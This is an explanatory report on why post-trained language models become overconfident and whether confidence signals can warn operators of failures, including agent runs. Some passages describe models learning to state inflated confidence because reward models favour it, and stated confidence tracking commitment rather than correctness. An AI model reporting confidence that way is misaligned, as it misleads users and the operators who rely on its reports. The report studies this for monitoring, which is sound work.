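
Post-training usually combines several methods. *Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to reproduce example answers. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), developers train a separate *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model.

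Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The large pretrained models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, provided that the options had letters and the model saw all of them before choosing. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. Across tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, calibration error did not noticeably correlate with accuracy, so it was already a poor guide to which tasks a model did badly on. The RLHF versions looked miscalibrated, but using the same temperature of 2.5 throughout made them fairly well calibrated on several tests.

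OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect widely known. Post-training raised the model's expected calibration error (ECE) about tenfold, from 0.007 to 0.074, on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Yet the pretrained and post-trained versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exams. Post-training also brought large gains on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model picks true statements over appealing false ones, and OpenAI credits post-training with better adherence to desired behavior.

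Newer open models show the same pattern. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared pretrained and post-trained versions of six models on MMLU, measuring confidence by token probability. The figures below for the post-trained models are for the usual chat format.

| Model | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, post-trained | ECE, pretrained | ECE, post-trained |
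|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.245 |

Du and colleagues proposed treating a 50% rise in ECE as a warning of falling accuracy in models retrained on synthetic text. Their rule would have raised an alarm for all six models, but accuracy rose in every one. These results show that the rule does not carry over to ordinary post-training.

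Outsiders cannot easily check whether the leading laboratories' latest models follow the pattern. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

### Why post-training makes models overconfident

The reward model is one cause of the loss of calibration. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, took identical answers and attached a confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy and 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently rated the confident copy higher, whether the answer was good or bad. When the researchers attached the low score to the better of two different answers and the high score to the worse one, the reward models rated the worse answer higher much more often than they did without confidence scores.

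A language model trained on such rewards therefore gets more reward for stating high confidence, whether or not it is right. In Leng and colleagues' tests, models stated a wide range of confidence levels before RLHF and mostly gave values near the top of the scale afterwards. Training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, raised ECE and lowered AUROC while generally improving accuracy.

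The bias may be more against doubt than in favor of certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that one reward model gave plain statements a score of 4.03, statements with added expressions of certainty 0.82, and hedged statements −1.86. A reward model that simply favored certainty would have scored the second group highest.

Reinforcement learning can also cause overconfidence when the rewards are perfectly accurate. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, explain this by comparing what the training methods optimize. Suppose that for some type of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B is right 30% of the time, and the model can't tell the two cases apart. Let $q$ be the probability it gives to A. Supervised fine-tuning on the right answers maximizes

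$$0.7\log q + 0.3\log(1-q),$$

which is highest at $q = 0.7$, the true frequency. Reinforcement learning with one point for each right answer maximizes

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q,$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. Algorithms such as PPO limit how far each update can move the model, but many small updates can still concentrate nearly all the probability on A.

In this example, training on rewards improves accuracy but worsens calibration. A model that samples its answers with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 is right 58% of the time. The reward-trained model always answers A and is right 70% of the time, but its confidence is close to 100%. Its overconfidence doesn't mean it has learned anything false about the question.

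Xie and colleagues tested the theory on Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model that had already gone through reinforcement learning. They trained copies of it on the same data using three methods, including GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to PPO. The table gives averages over seven tasks.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
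| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

ECE fell with both GRPO and DPO, and only DPO lowered AUROC, although the abstract describes both methods as having "degraded confidence reliability". Xie and colleagues attribute the fall in ECE to higher accuracy, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy when a model is overconfident. That fits GRPO well, since accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8. Because the starting model was already overconfident, the experiment shows that supervised fine-tuning can repair an overconfident model, but not that reinforcement learning damages a calibrated one.

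*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) offers a cleaner comparison, though of only one model family. It follows a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model from pretraining through supervised fine-tuning to DPO. As the theory predicts, the pretrained and fine-tuned versions were better calibrated than the DPO version, which was significantly miscalibrated.

Another explanation is that most benchmarks reward guessing. They give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense's summary of Kalai and colleagues (2025). A guess with a 20% chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so a model trained to score well should never abstain. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise the expected score only above 75% confidence. The current grading explains why models answer when they should admit ignorance, but it explains high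 ECE less well. A model could guess at every question and still report 20% confidence in the guess, and multiple-choice tests such as MMLU don't let it abstain.

The chat format also affects confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed post-trained models a question with a proposed answer and asked how likely the answer was to be right. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as part of the user's message. Average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own, depending on the measure of confidence. The effect varied widely between models. For confidence stated as a percentage, it was 1.5 points for the larger Llama model and 35 for the larger Qwen model.

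They propose a simple remedy of presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for confidence, which lowered ECE by 0.10 to 0.26 on average. However, they asked about all four options for each question, so three quarters of the proposed answers were wrong, and almost anything that lowered confidence would have reduced ECE. The benefit could be smaller for the answers that a model actually chooses. The chat format is also a minor cause of miscalibration compared with post-training. In their test of token probabilities, post-training itself raised ECE by 0.131 on average, and the chat format added only 0.027.

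### Can an operator just reset the baseline?

Calibration could still be a warning sign within one version of a model. An operator could measure confidence and ECE on familiar questions after each stage of training, treat those values as normal, and look for departures from them. A stable overconfidence of ten points would not hide such departures, just as a scale that always reads two kilograms too high can still show weight loss. The operator would also need to keep the prompt format fixed, because moving an answer from the model's turn to the user's can change ECE even when the model stays the same.

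The approach works only if the post-trained model's confidence still varies with its chance of being right, because resetting the baseline can't restore that relationship once it is lost. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that the relationship was weaker in the chat version of Llama 2 7B than in the pretrained version. They asked each question 12 times and used the spread of the answers as a measure of uncertainty. On trivia questions, the AUROC for predicting which answers were right was 0.875 for the pretrained model and 0.792 for the chat model. On a set of real search queries, it was 0.778 and 0.681 respectively.

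The chat model was also more sensitive to wording. Spreading the 12 samples over six paraphrases of each question raised the chat model's AUROC on the trivia questions to 0.836 but barely changed the pretrained model's. A harmless change in users' phrasing could therefore move the chat model's apparent uncertainty further from its baseline, which might cause false alarms.

Even when post-training preserves the ranking, it can leave confidence values bunched at the extremes. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents when a model's confidence in a trivia answer falls below a threshold. With the starting Qwen model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search only from 25% to 31%. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased it from 2% to 84%. The starting model's confidence was still useful, since searching on the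 25% of questions below the lower threshold gave about half the accuracy gain of searching on all of them. But few of its confidence values were intermediate, so a monitor would have little chance to detect a gradual decline in confidence before answers went wrong.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) comes closest to testing how post-training changes behavior under shift. The study used pretrained and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 70B and 405B. The models received the early growth of 100 simulated epidemics as unlabelled numbers and forecast new infections up to 210 steps ahead. In each epidemic, a public health intervention later ended the exponential growth. Another 100 series grew linearly and never crashed.

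Each forecast gave five points of a probability distribution, including the values that the outcome should fall below 10% and 90% of the time. The researchers scored the forecasts with the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS), where lower scores are better. The CRPS applies the Brier score at every possible threshold and adds up the results.

At the longest horizon, post-training made the epidemic forecasts significantly worse at both model sizes. It multiplied the error score by at least ten in 41% of epidemics for the smaller model and 63% for the larger one. It caused no such worsening on the straight-line series at either size. An operator who had set a baseline on steady series would have had no warning that the post-trained model would do so much worse when growth broke off.

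The result is limited as evidence about calibration. The comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the post-trained versions also went through other kinds of post-training. CRPS depends on a forecast's precision as well as its calibration, so the result isn't directly comparable with a change in ECE. The models also made their forecasts before the break, when nothing in the data showed it was coming. The study therefore tests whether the models allowed enough for a possible break, not whether they became less confident once the inputs had changed.

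Sometimes a model mentions a risk to its forecast but doesn't adjust for it. Claude Opus 4.6, given data from Brazil's hyperinflation in the late 1980s, wrote that a currency reform could stabilize prices. It still followed the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high. Reading the model's reasoning would have revealed a doubt that its forecast did not reflect.

Merrill and colleagues also show that the choice of test can hide this kind of failure. Across 27 or 28 models forecasting events in a simulated strategy game, more capable models did better on yes-or-no questions, with a rank correlation of 0.45 between capability and forecast quality. When the models had to forecast a full range of values far ahead in the same worlds, the correlation was −0.42. The more capable models put the top of the range too high, an error that a question about one ordinary threshold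 doesn't penalize. A labelled probe set of yes-or-no questions would have shown an improvement.

None of these studies directly tests the baseline approach, which would require exposing both versions of one model to the same gradual shift and comparing when each version's ECE rose above its own normal level. Şenol's results from long conversations are some evidence against relying on the approach, because GPT-4o-mini, a post-trained model, kept giving fairly consistent answers while its accuracy collapsed.

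### Restoring calibration

If post-training causes the overconfidence, developers can try to correct it during post-training or afterwards. The simplest correction is to refit the confidence values on labelled examples. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) did this for the stated confidence of two OpenAI models on a dataset of edited humorous headlines. ECE fell from 0.329 to about 0.03 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.270 to about 0.01 for GPT-5-nano. But the Brier scores after refitting were 0.235 and 0.233, only slightly better than the 0.25 that a constant 50% confidence would give. The refitted confidence matched the models' overall accuracy but was little help in identifying which answers were wrong.

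Other methods adjust the correction to the input. *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024) predicts a separate temperature for each token and reports calibration 10% to 50% better than earlier methods on three benchmarks. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) uses the better-calibrated pretrained model as a reference to correct the post-trained model without changing its weights.

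Further training can reduce calibration error more than temperature scaling does. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) added a calibration term to supervised fine-tuning and cut a DPO model's calibration error from 0.195 to 0.024, compared with 0.113 for temperature scaling. Fine-tuning without the calibration term reached 90% accuracy but left the model poorly calibrated, which suggests that the success of supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3 may not generalize. Training with the calibration term alone almost eliminated calibration error, but it did so by pushing the model towards random guessing, with 25% accuracy.

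Leng and colleagues changed the rewards instead. One of their methods retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on good answers and low confidence on bad ones. On school mathematics problems, this reduced ECE by 6.4 points compared with ordinary PPO and raised accuracy by 2.7 points. Their other method leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its score. If $\hat{r}$ is the score for an answer without its confidence statement, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent scores and $s$ is the stated confidence, the new reward is

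$$r = \hat{r} + 2(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5).$$

If the average score is 1.0, an answer that scores 1.5 earns 1.9 when the model states 90% confidence and 1.1 when it states 10%. An answer that scores 0.5 earns 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.9 at 10%. The adjustment pushes confidence in the right direction, but it doesn't reward accurate percentages. Because the formula is linear in the stated confidence $s$, a model that expects to score even slightly above average does best by stating 100%. The method also relies on the reward model to judge which answers are good.

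Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, avoid this problem by subtracting a Brier penalty from the reward for a right answer. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $q$, the expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2\bigr] = p^2 - (p-q)^2.$$

The model does best by stating $q = p$, which gives an expected reward of $p^2$. This increases with $p$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Unlike a reward based on calibration error alone, this one gives no advantage to random guessing.

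Better calibration helps with early warning only if it holds on inputs unlike those used in training, and the evidence on that is mixed. Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before attempting a question, whether they could answer it. When the models were trained only on trivia, their predictions still helped separate the arithmetic, coding and story-completion questions they could answer from those they couldn't, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated. Xie, Liu and Yao trained and tested on the same seven tasks, so their low ECE of 0.034 does not show how well calibrated the models would be on other tasks, and they warn that confidence may be unreliable on out-of-distribution questions. Damani and colleagues found that their method improved calibration on unfamiliar tasks while ordinary reinforcement learning made it worse, but they note that calibration error often remained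 high.

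## Which measure of a language model's confidence should be watched?

The best measure depends on the model and the operator's access to it. Token probabilities are the best guide to correctness in models that answer directly, but they are weaker in models that reason at length first, and many services don't provide them. Stated confidence is easy to get from any model, but it reflects whether the model will keep an answer more than whether the answer is right. Sample agreement can be measured from text alone, but it requires several runs per question. None of these measures has reliably tracked accuracy when the questions change.

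### Computing the measures on one question

Suppose a model answers the question "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" with "Mary Shelley". The figures in this example are invented.

*Token-probability confidence* multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens. If the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.70 and then gives "Shelley" 0.57, the answer's probability is 0.40. This is low partly because the model often follows "Mary" with "Wollstonecraft Shelley", which names the same person. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because the answer is a single letter. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) points out another weakness, that token probabilities show how well words fit together. The words in "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows" fit together even though the sentence is false.

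The *probability of "True"* comes from a second query, using a method that Kadavath and colleagues described. The operator shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the token "True". Here it might be 0.85.

When asked for a percentage, the model might give a *stated confidence* of 95%.

*Sample agreement* compares the answer $\tilde{Y}$ with $M$ further answers $\hat{Y}_i$ to the same question:

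$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\{\hat{Y}_i = \tilde{Y}\}.$$

Suppose ten more runs give "Mary Shelley" four times, "Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley" three times, "Percy Shelley" twice and "Lord Byron" once. Agreement is 0.40 if answers must match in wording and 0.70 if they only need to match in meaning.

*Semantic entropy*, which Farquhar and colleagues (2024) used in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, also groups the answers by meaning. It then measures how widely they are spread over the groups. With shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, it is

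$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.80.$$

Semantic entropy would be zero if all ten answers meant the same thing. Unlike agreement, it distinguishes a model that alternates between two authors from one that names a different author each time it departs from its most common answer. But it isn't a probability, so an operator must convert it to one before computing ECE.

| Measure | Result | Access needed | Extra cost |
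|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.40 | Token probabilities | None |
| Probability of "True" | 0.85 | Token probabilities, or repeated sampling | One short query |
| Stated confidence | 0.95 | Text | A few tokens |
| Sample agreement, by meaning | 0.70 | Text | Ten runs and a way to compare meanings |
| Semantic entropy | 0.80 (lower is surer) | Text | Ten runs and a way to compare meanings |

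An operator who accepts answers with confidence above 0.80 would accept this one if they used stated confidence or the probability of "True", but reject it if they used token probability or agreement.

The extra runs can be worth the compute. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) describes semantic uncertainty as the most robust signal it evaluated, but also as compute-intensive. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) reports that semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task in tests by Farquhar and colleagues. In the paper's own simulation, cutting a model's error rate from 25% to 5% meant withholding 52% of its right answers at an AUROC of 0.71, and still about 28% at 0.85.

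### The dispute over stated confidence

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that models trained with RLHF were often better calibrated when they stated their confidence. The table gives ECE for two OpenAI models on trivia (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). For the last column, the models gave four guesses with a probability for each.

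| Model and test | Model's probabilities | Stated, one guess | Stated, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, TriviaQA | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| ChatGPT, SciQ | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| ChatGPT, TruthfulQA | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

Many of the models didn't reveal their token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them by asking each question ten times and counting the most common answer. The first column therefore measures sample agreement, although people often cite the result as evidence that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities, which post-training tends to distort. The advantage of stated confidence also depended on the model. Claude 1, with one guess, had a higher ECE for stated confidence than for sampling on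 both SciQ and TruthfulQA.

Xiong and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion after testing five models, including GPT-4. The models' stated confidence was mostly between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, but their accuracy on school mathematics problems was far lower. Methods that used only the model's text were also poor at identifying errors. In one comparison, their AUROC was 0.522, against 0.605 for methods with access to the model's internals.

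The two results are compatible because stated confidence can be better calibrated than an alternative and still be badly overconfident, as GPT-4's figures on TruthfulQA show.

Recent results for discrimination vary even more. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested two model families on 100 TriviaQA questions. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for one and 0.937 for the other, while agreement with three extra answers had AUROCs of only 0.765 and 0.790. These figures are based on nine errors by one model and eight by the other, and three extra answers allow only four levels of agreement. Stated confidence has done far worse on harder questions.

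### Confidence guides what a model does

The confidence that researchers extract from a model might have little to do with how the model behaves. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use their confidence to decide when to abstain. They first recorded confidence on 1,000 factual questions with four options each, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to abstain and a warning to avoid errors.

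GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in the first round. In the second round, it abstained on 56.6% and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly. A 0.1 increase in its first-round confidence, measured from token probabilities after temperature scaling, lowered its chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points. Question difficulty predicted abstention much less well.

To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers changed the confidence inside Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They averaged its internal activations separately over 25 questions it answered correctly with high confidence and 25 it answered correctly with low confidence. They then added or subtracted the difference between the two averages while the model worked on 500 other questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed hardest towards low confidence and on 7.0% when pushed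 hardest towards high confidence. In a statistical analysis, the change in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect, and a change in how the model acted on a given level of confidence accounted for 26%.

This result makes abstention a possible signal for an operator who can't see token probabilities, since a sudden rise in refusals to answer may indicate falling confidence. But the signal can mislead. In the same experiment, the model answered 33.5% of the questions when pushed towards low confidence and got 59.2% of those right. When pushed towards high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. Wrong answers therefore rose from about 14% of all questions to 43% while the model looked more confident and abstained less.

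Abstention rates also varied from 27% to 82% across the four models tested, so an operator would need a separate baseline for each.

### Stated confidence tracks commitment more than correctness

In that study, token-probability confidence and stated confidence correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict abstention when the other was known. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) followed up by examining what stated confidence measures.

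Each model answered a question and stated its confidence, without knowing that another decision would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose either to commit, which would show the answer to a user, or to abstain. For each measure, Kumaran took the AUROC for predicting this decision and subtracted the AUROC for predicting whether the answer was right. The difference should be near zero for a measure that only estimates correctness, unless the decision simply follows that measure.

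Four models that answer without written reasoning (Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B) answered questions from two tests, a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA and the harder MMLU-Pro. They stated their confidence by choosing one of ten labelled levels. The table gives the range across the eight model-test pairs.

| Measure | AUROC for correctness | AUROC for decision minus AUROC for correctness |
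|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.62 to 0.80 | −0.06 to +0.14 |
| Stated confidence | 0.53 to 0.65 | +0.05 to +0.26 |

The average difference across all eight models, four tests and two ways of asking was +0.16 for stated confidence and not distinguishable from zero for token probabilities.

This result would be less interesting if the model simply abstained whenever its stated confidence fell below some threshold, because stated confidence would then predict abstention very well even if it were just a noisy estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict and tested what was left. The remainder still predicted whether the model abstained, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. So stated confidence contains information about the model's readiness to commit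 that isn't evidence about whether the answer is correct. This conclusion assumes that token probabilities capture most of the evidence about correctness that stated confidence contains.

Measurements inside Gemma 4 support the same conclusion. A simple classifier could predict whether the model would later abstain, with an AUROC of 0.94, from its activations immediately after it answered and before anyone mentioned abstaining. A similar classifier that predicted whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66.

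A fall in stated confidence might therefore reflect greater caution with no change in accuracy. Stated confidence can also vary so little that an alarm would have almost nothing to detect. When Gemma 4 gave percentages on MMLU-Pro, over 98% of them were 100.

The case for token probabilities is weaker in *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before answering. By the time such a model writes its answer, it has usually settled on one in its reasoning, so the final token's probability no longer reflects earlier doubts. Kumaran tested four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2, on up to four tests. Stated confidence again tracked the decision more than correctness in 15 of 16 combinations. But it identified right answers better than token probabilities did in four of the seven combinations where both measures were available. Despite its faults, stated confidence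 may therefore be the better choice for a reasoning model.

### Models trained to predict their own accuracy

Developers can also train a model to give better confidence estimates. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) did this with a reward that includes a Brier penalty and is equivalent to the one Damani and colleagues used. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%.

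For early warning, though, we need to know what such a model has learned and whether that works on unfamiliar questions. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) studied this in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, using ten small open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families. They trained each model to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, the probability it would give to the right option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test questions came from categories not used in training.

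Before training, stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.04 with accuracy, while the trained predictions had a correlation of 0.73. Part of the improvement may come from reading the trained predictions directly from the model's activations instead of asking the model for a number. The training left the adapted model unable to answer questions, so an operator would have to run it alongside the original.

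The predictions turned out to track two different things. One was accuracy itself. The other was *output consistency*, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on one of the $M$ options:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of those probabilities. Suppose a model gives 0.97 to a wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three. Its accuracy on that question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88.

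On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the predictions followed accuracy more closely than consistency. For Qwen3.5-9B, their correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions, where the test covered whole specialties left out of training, the predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model never predicted an accuracy below the chance level of 25% on the medical questions, although its actual accuracy on many of them was lower because it reliably chose the same wrong option.

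The same change occurred when Yax and colleagues took models trained on arithmetic and tested them on science or medicine. It also occurred across individual questions, where the less similar in meaning a question was to the nearest training questions, the more closely the predictions matched consistency instead of accuracy.

This helps explain Kadavath and colleagues' finding that self-prediction learned from trivia still ranked answers on other tasks but was poorly calibrated there. The part that carries over to new topics is useful as long as a model's consistent answers are mostly right, but it can't reveal that a shift has made the model consistently wrong. The models were small and answered without reasoning, so larger reasoning models may behave differently.

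### What hedging words convey

Users usually see a model's confidence in phrases such as "I think" or "it is likely", and rarely as a number. An operator could easily count these phrases across thousands of replies, but they only weakly reflect the model's internal uncertainty.

Yona and colleagues describe a score that compares how confident a statement sounds with the model's internal confidence, measured by how rarely its repeated answers contradict the statement. If a reader would take "It was certainly Mary Shelley" as 95% confidence and 70% of repeated answers are compatible with it, the mismatch is 0.25 and the statement scores 0.75. The overall score averages the statement scores at each level of internal confidence, then weights the levels equally. A model scores 0.5 if its wording is unrelated to its internal confidence and 1 if the two match perfectly. Leading models typically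 score between 0.5 and 0.7.

A model might still use hedges consistently in its own way, for example by saying "perhaps" whenever its sampled answers to a question agree 80% of the time. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. For each phrase a model used, they calculated the average agreement among its sampled answers on one set of questions, then used that average to predict agreement when the phrase appeared elsewhere. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 on new questions from the same dataset and 0.26 on other datasets. The error was larger on other datasets for all 13 models, though only by 0.02 for Qwen3-32B.

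The order of the phrases from least to most confident seemed more stable, but for several models this was mainly because sentences with no hedge reliably had the highest agreement. When Liu and Cohan removed those sentences, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Counting how many replies contain any hedge may therefore be safer than interpreting the particular words.

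Training can improve the match between a model's wording and its sample agreement. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) reports average scores of 0.82 and 0.83 for two models with 8 billion parameters. Even a perfect match would make the wording only as informative as sample agreement.

### When the questions change

Comparing results across tests gives some idea of how each measure behaves under shift. Tian and colleagues found that ECE was higher on questions that invite misconceptions than on trivia for every measure they tried on ChatGPT. It rose from 0.140 to 0.451 for sample agreement, from 0.164 to 0.470 for the probability of "True", and from 0.068 to 0.389 for stated confidence with one guess.

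*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) applies three measures of confidence to the same chains of reasoning. One uses token probabilities at each step. Another also uses the model's internal activations to carry uncertainty forward from earlier steps. The third generates ten continuations from each of up to 20 points in the reasoning and counts how many agree with the original. The table shows averages for two models on olympiad mathematics (AIME), reasoning about stories (MuSR) and very hard expert questions (HLE).

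| Model and test | Accuracy | Token probabilities | With activations | Sample agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B, AIME | 0.869 | 0.795 | 0.885 | 0.787 |
| QwQ-32B, MuSR | 0.653 | 0.665 | 0.736 | 0.806 |
| QwQ-32B, HLE | 0.112 | 0.607 | 0.820 | 0.700 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, AIME | 0.628 | 0.909 | 0.763 | 0.734 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, MuSR | 0.639 | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.612 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, HLE | 0.063 | 0.726 | 0.714 | 0.653 |

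For QwQ, accuracy is 76 percentage points lower on HLE than on AIME, but no confidence measure falls by more than 19 points. The DeepSeek model's accuracy, by contrast, is about the same on AIME and MuSR, but its token-probability confidence is 0.23 lower on MuSR. That is a bigger drop than on HLE, where the model gets almost everything wrong. An alarm on token probabilities, set using AIME, would therefore have reacted more strongly to the change to MuSR than to the change to HLE.

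These measures average confidence over the steps of the reasoning, so we shouldn't expect them to equal the accuracy of the final answer. The tests differ in format as well as difficulty, but an operator whose users move between kinds of task faces the same complication and would need a separate baseline for each kind.

Even the wording of the request affects the confidence score. When Meyer and colleagues used equivalent prompts to ask for confidence in the same answers, the scores changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average. At a threshold of 0.8, these changes reversed 4% to 9% of the decisions.

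### Disagreement between measures

If each measure has different faults, a growing gap between two of them might be a warning. For example, a model might keep stating 95% confidence while its sample agreement drops from 0.90 to 0.60, and an operator could see this without any labels. But an alarm on agreement alone would also go off. Watching the gap would help only if harmless changes moved both measures together, because the gap would then give fewer false alarms.

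None of the studies discussed here tests disagreement between measures as an alarm, but some of their results are relevant. Gani and colleagues found that the measures often disagree substantially about the same reasoning, so a gap is not unusual in itself. The gap also doesn't necessarily grow as accuracy falls. In the table above, the DeepSeek model's token-probability confidence exceeds agreement by 0.175 on AIME but by only 0.073 on HLE, where accuracy is much lower.

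Kumaran also found that when a model answers directly, stating more confidence than its token probabilities would predict barely helps predict whether the answer is right. Token probabilities remain informative about correctness once stated confidence is known, with a median AUROC of 0.69, so an operator who has them could watch them alone.

Combining measures has not clearly helped so far. Meyer and colleagues blended stated confidence with sample agreement in fixed proportions and found no statistically reliable gain. In their test, all the extra samples supported the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. If the model also states high confidence in such an answer, both measures are high and comparing them does not expose the error.

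## Do AI agents lose confidence before they fail at a task?

AI agents seldom lose confidence early enough, or selectively enough, to warn of failure. On web research tasks, an agent's confidence predicts little about the outcome until the run is almost over. It predicts more on some coding tasks, and training can help an agent recognize tasks it will probably fail. There is much less evidence that an agent can tell when a particular attempt is going wrong.

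Agents are a better test of early warning than single answers. A chatbot's wrong answer is already complete by the time anyone can check its confidence. An agent may take 30 steps to go wrong, so an operator who saw trouble at step 10 could stop the run and prevent any expense or damage from the other 20. But the operator can't compute calibration during a run, because a single run has only one outcome. The operator can only watch the agent's confidence, which helps if it falls in runs that will fail but not in those that will succeed.

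### Web research agents

In *Last Step Matters*, Li and colleagues tested how early this happens. Five open-weight models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, used a search engine and a page reader to answer questions from three benchmarks. BrowseComp asks for facts that are hard to find on the web, BrowseComp-zh is its Chinese counterpart, and HLE consists of the very hard expert questions mentioned earlier. Each model tried every question eight times. Runs averaged 32 steps on BrowseComp, 21 on BrowseComp-zh and 14 on HLE, with success rates of 32%, 50% and 34%.

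The agents stated a confidence between 0 and 100 at every step, and the researchers computed four more signals from token probabilities. For runs with at least 11 steps, they measured at every tenth of the run how well each signal predicted the outcome.

At the last step of a run, stated confidence separated success from failure well, with a mean AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Halfway through, no signal had a mean AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% of the run none had reached 0.70. Using the lowest confidence so far, instead of the current one, raised the halfway mean only to 0.62. Classifiers that combined five signals did no better than stated confidence alone.

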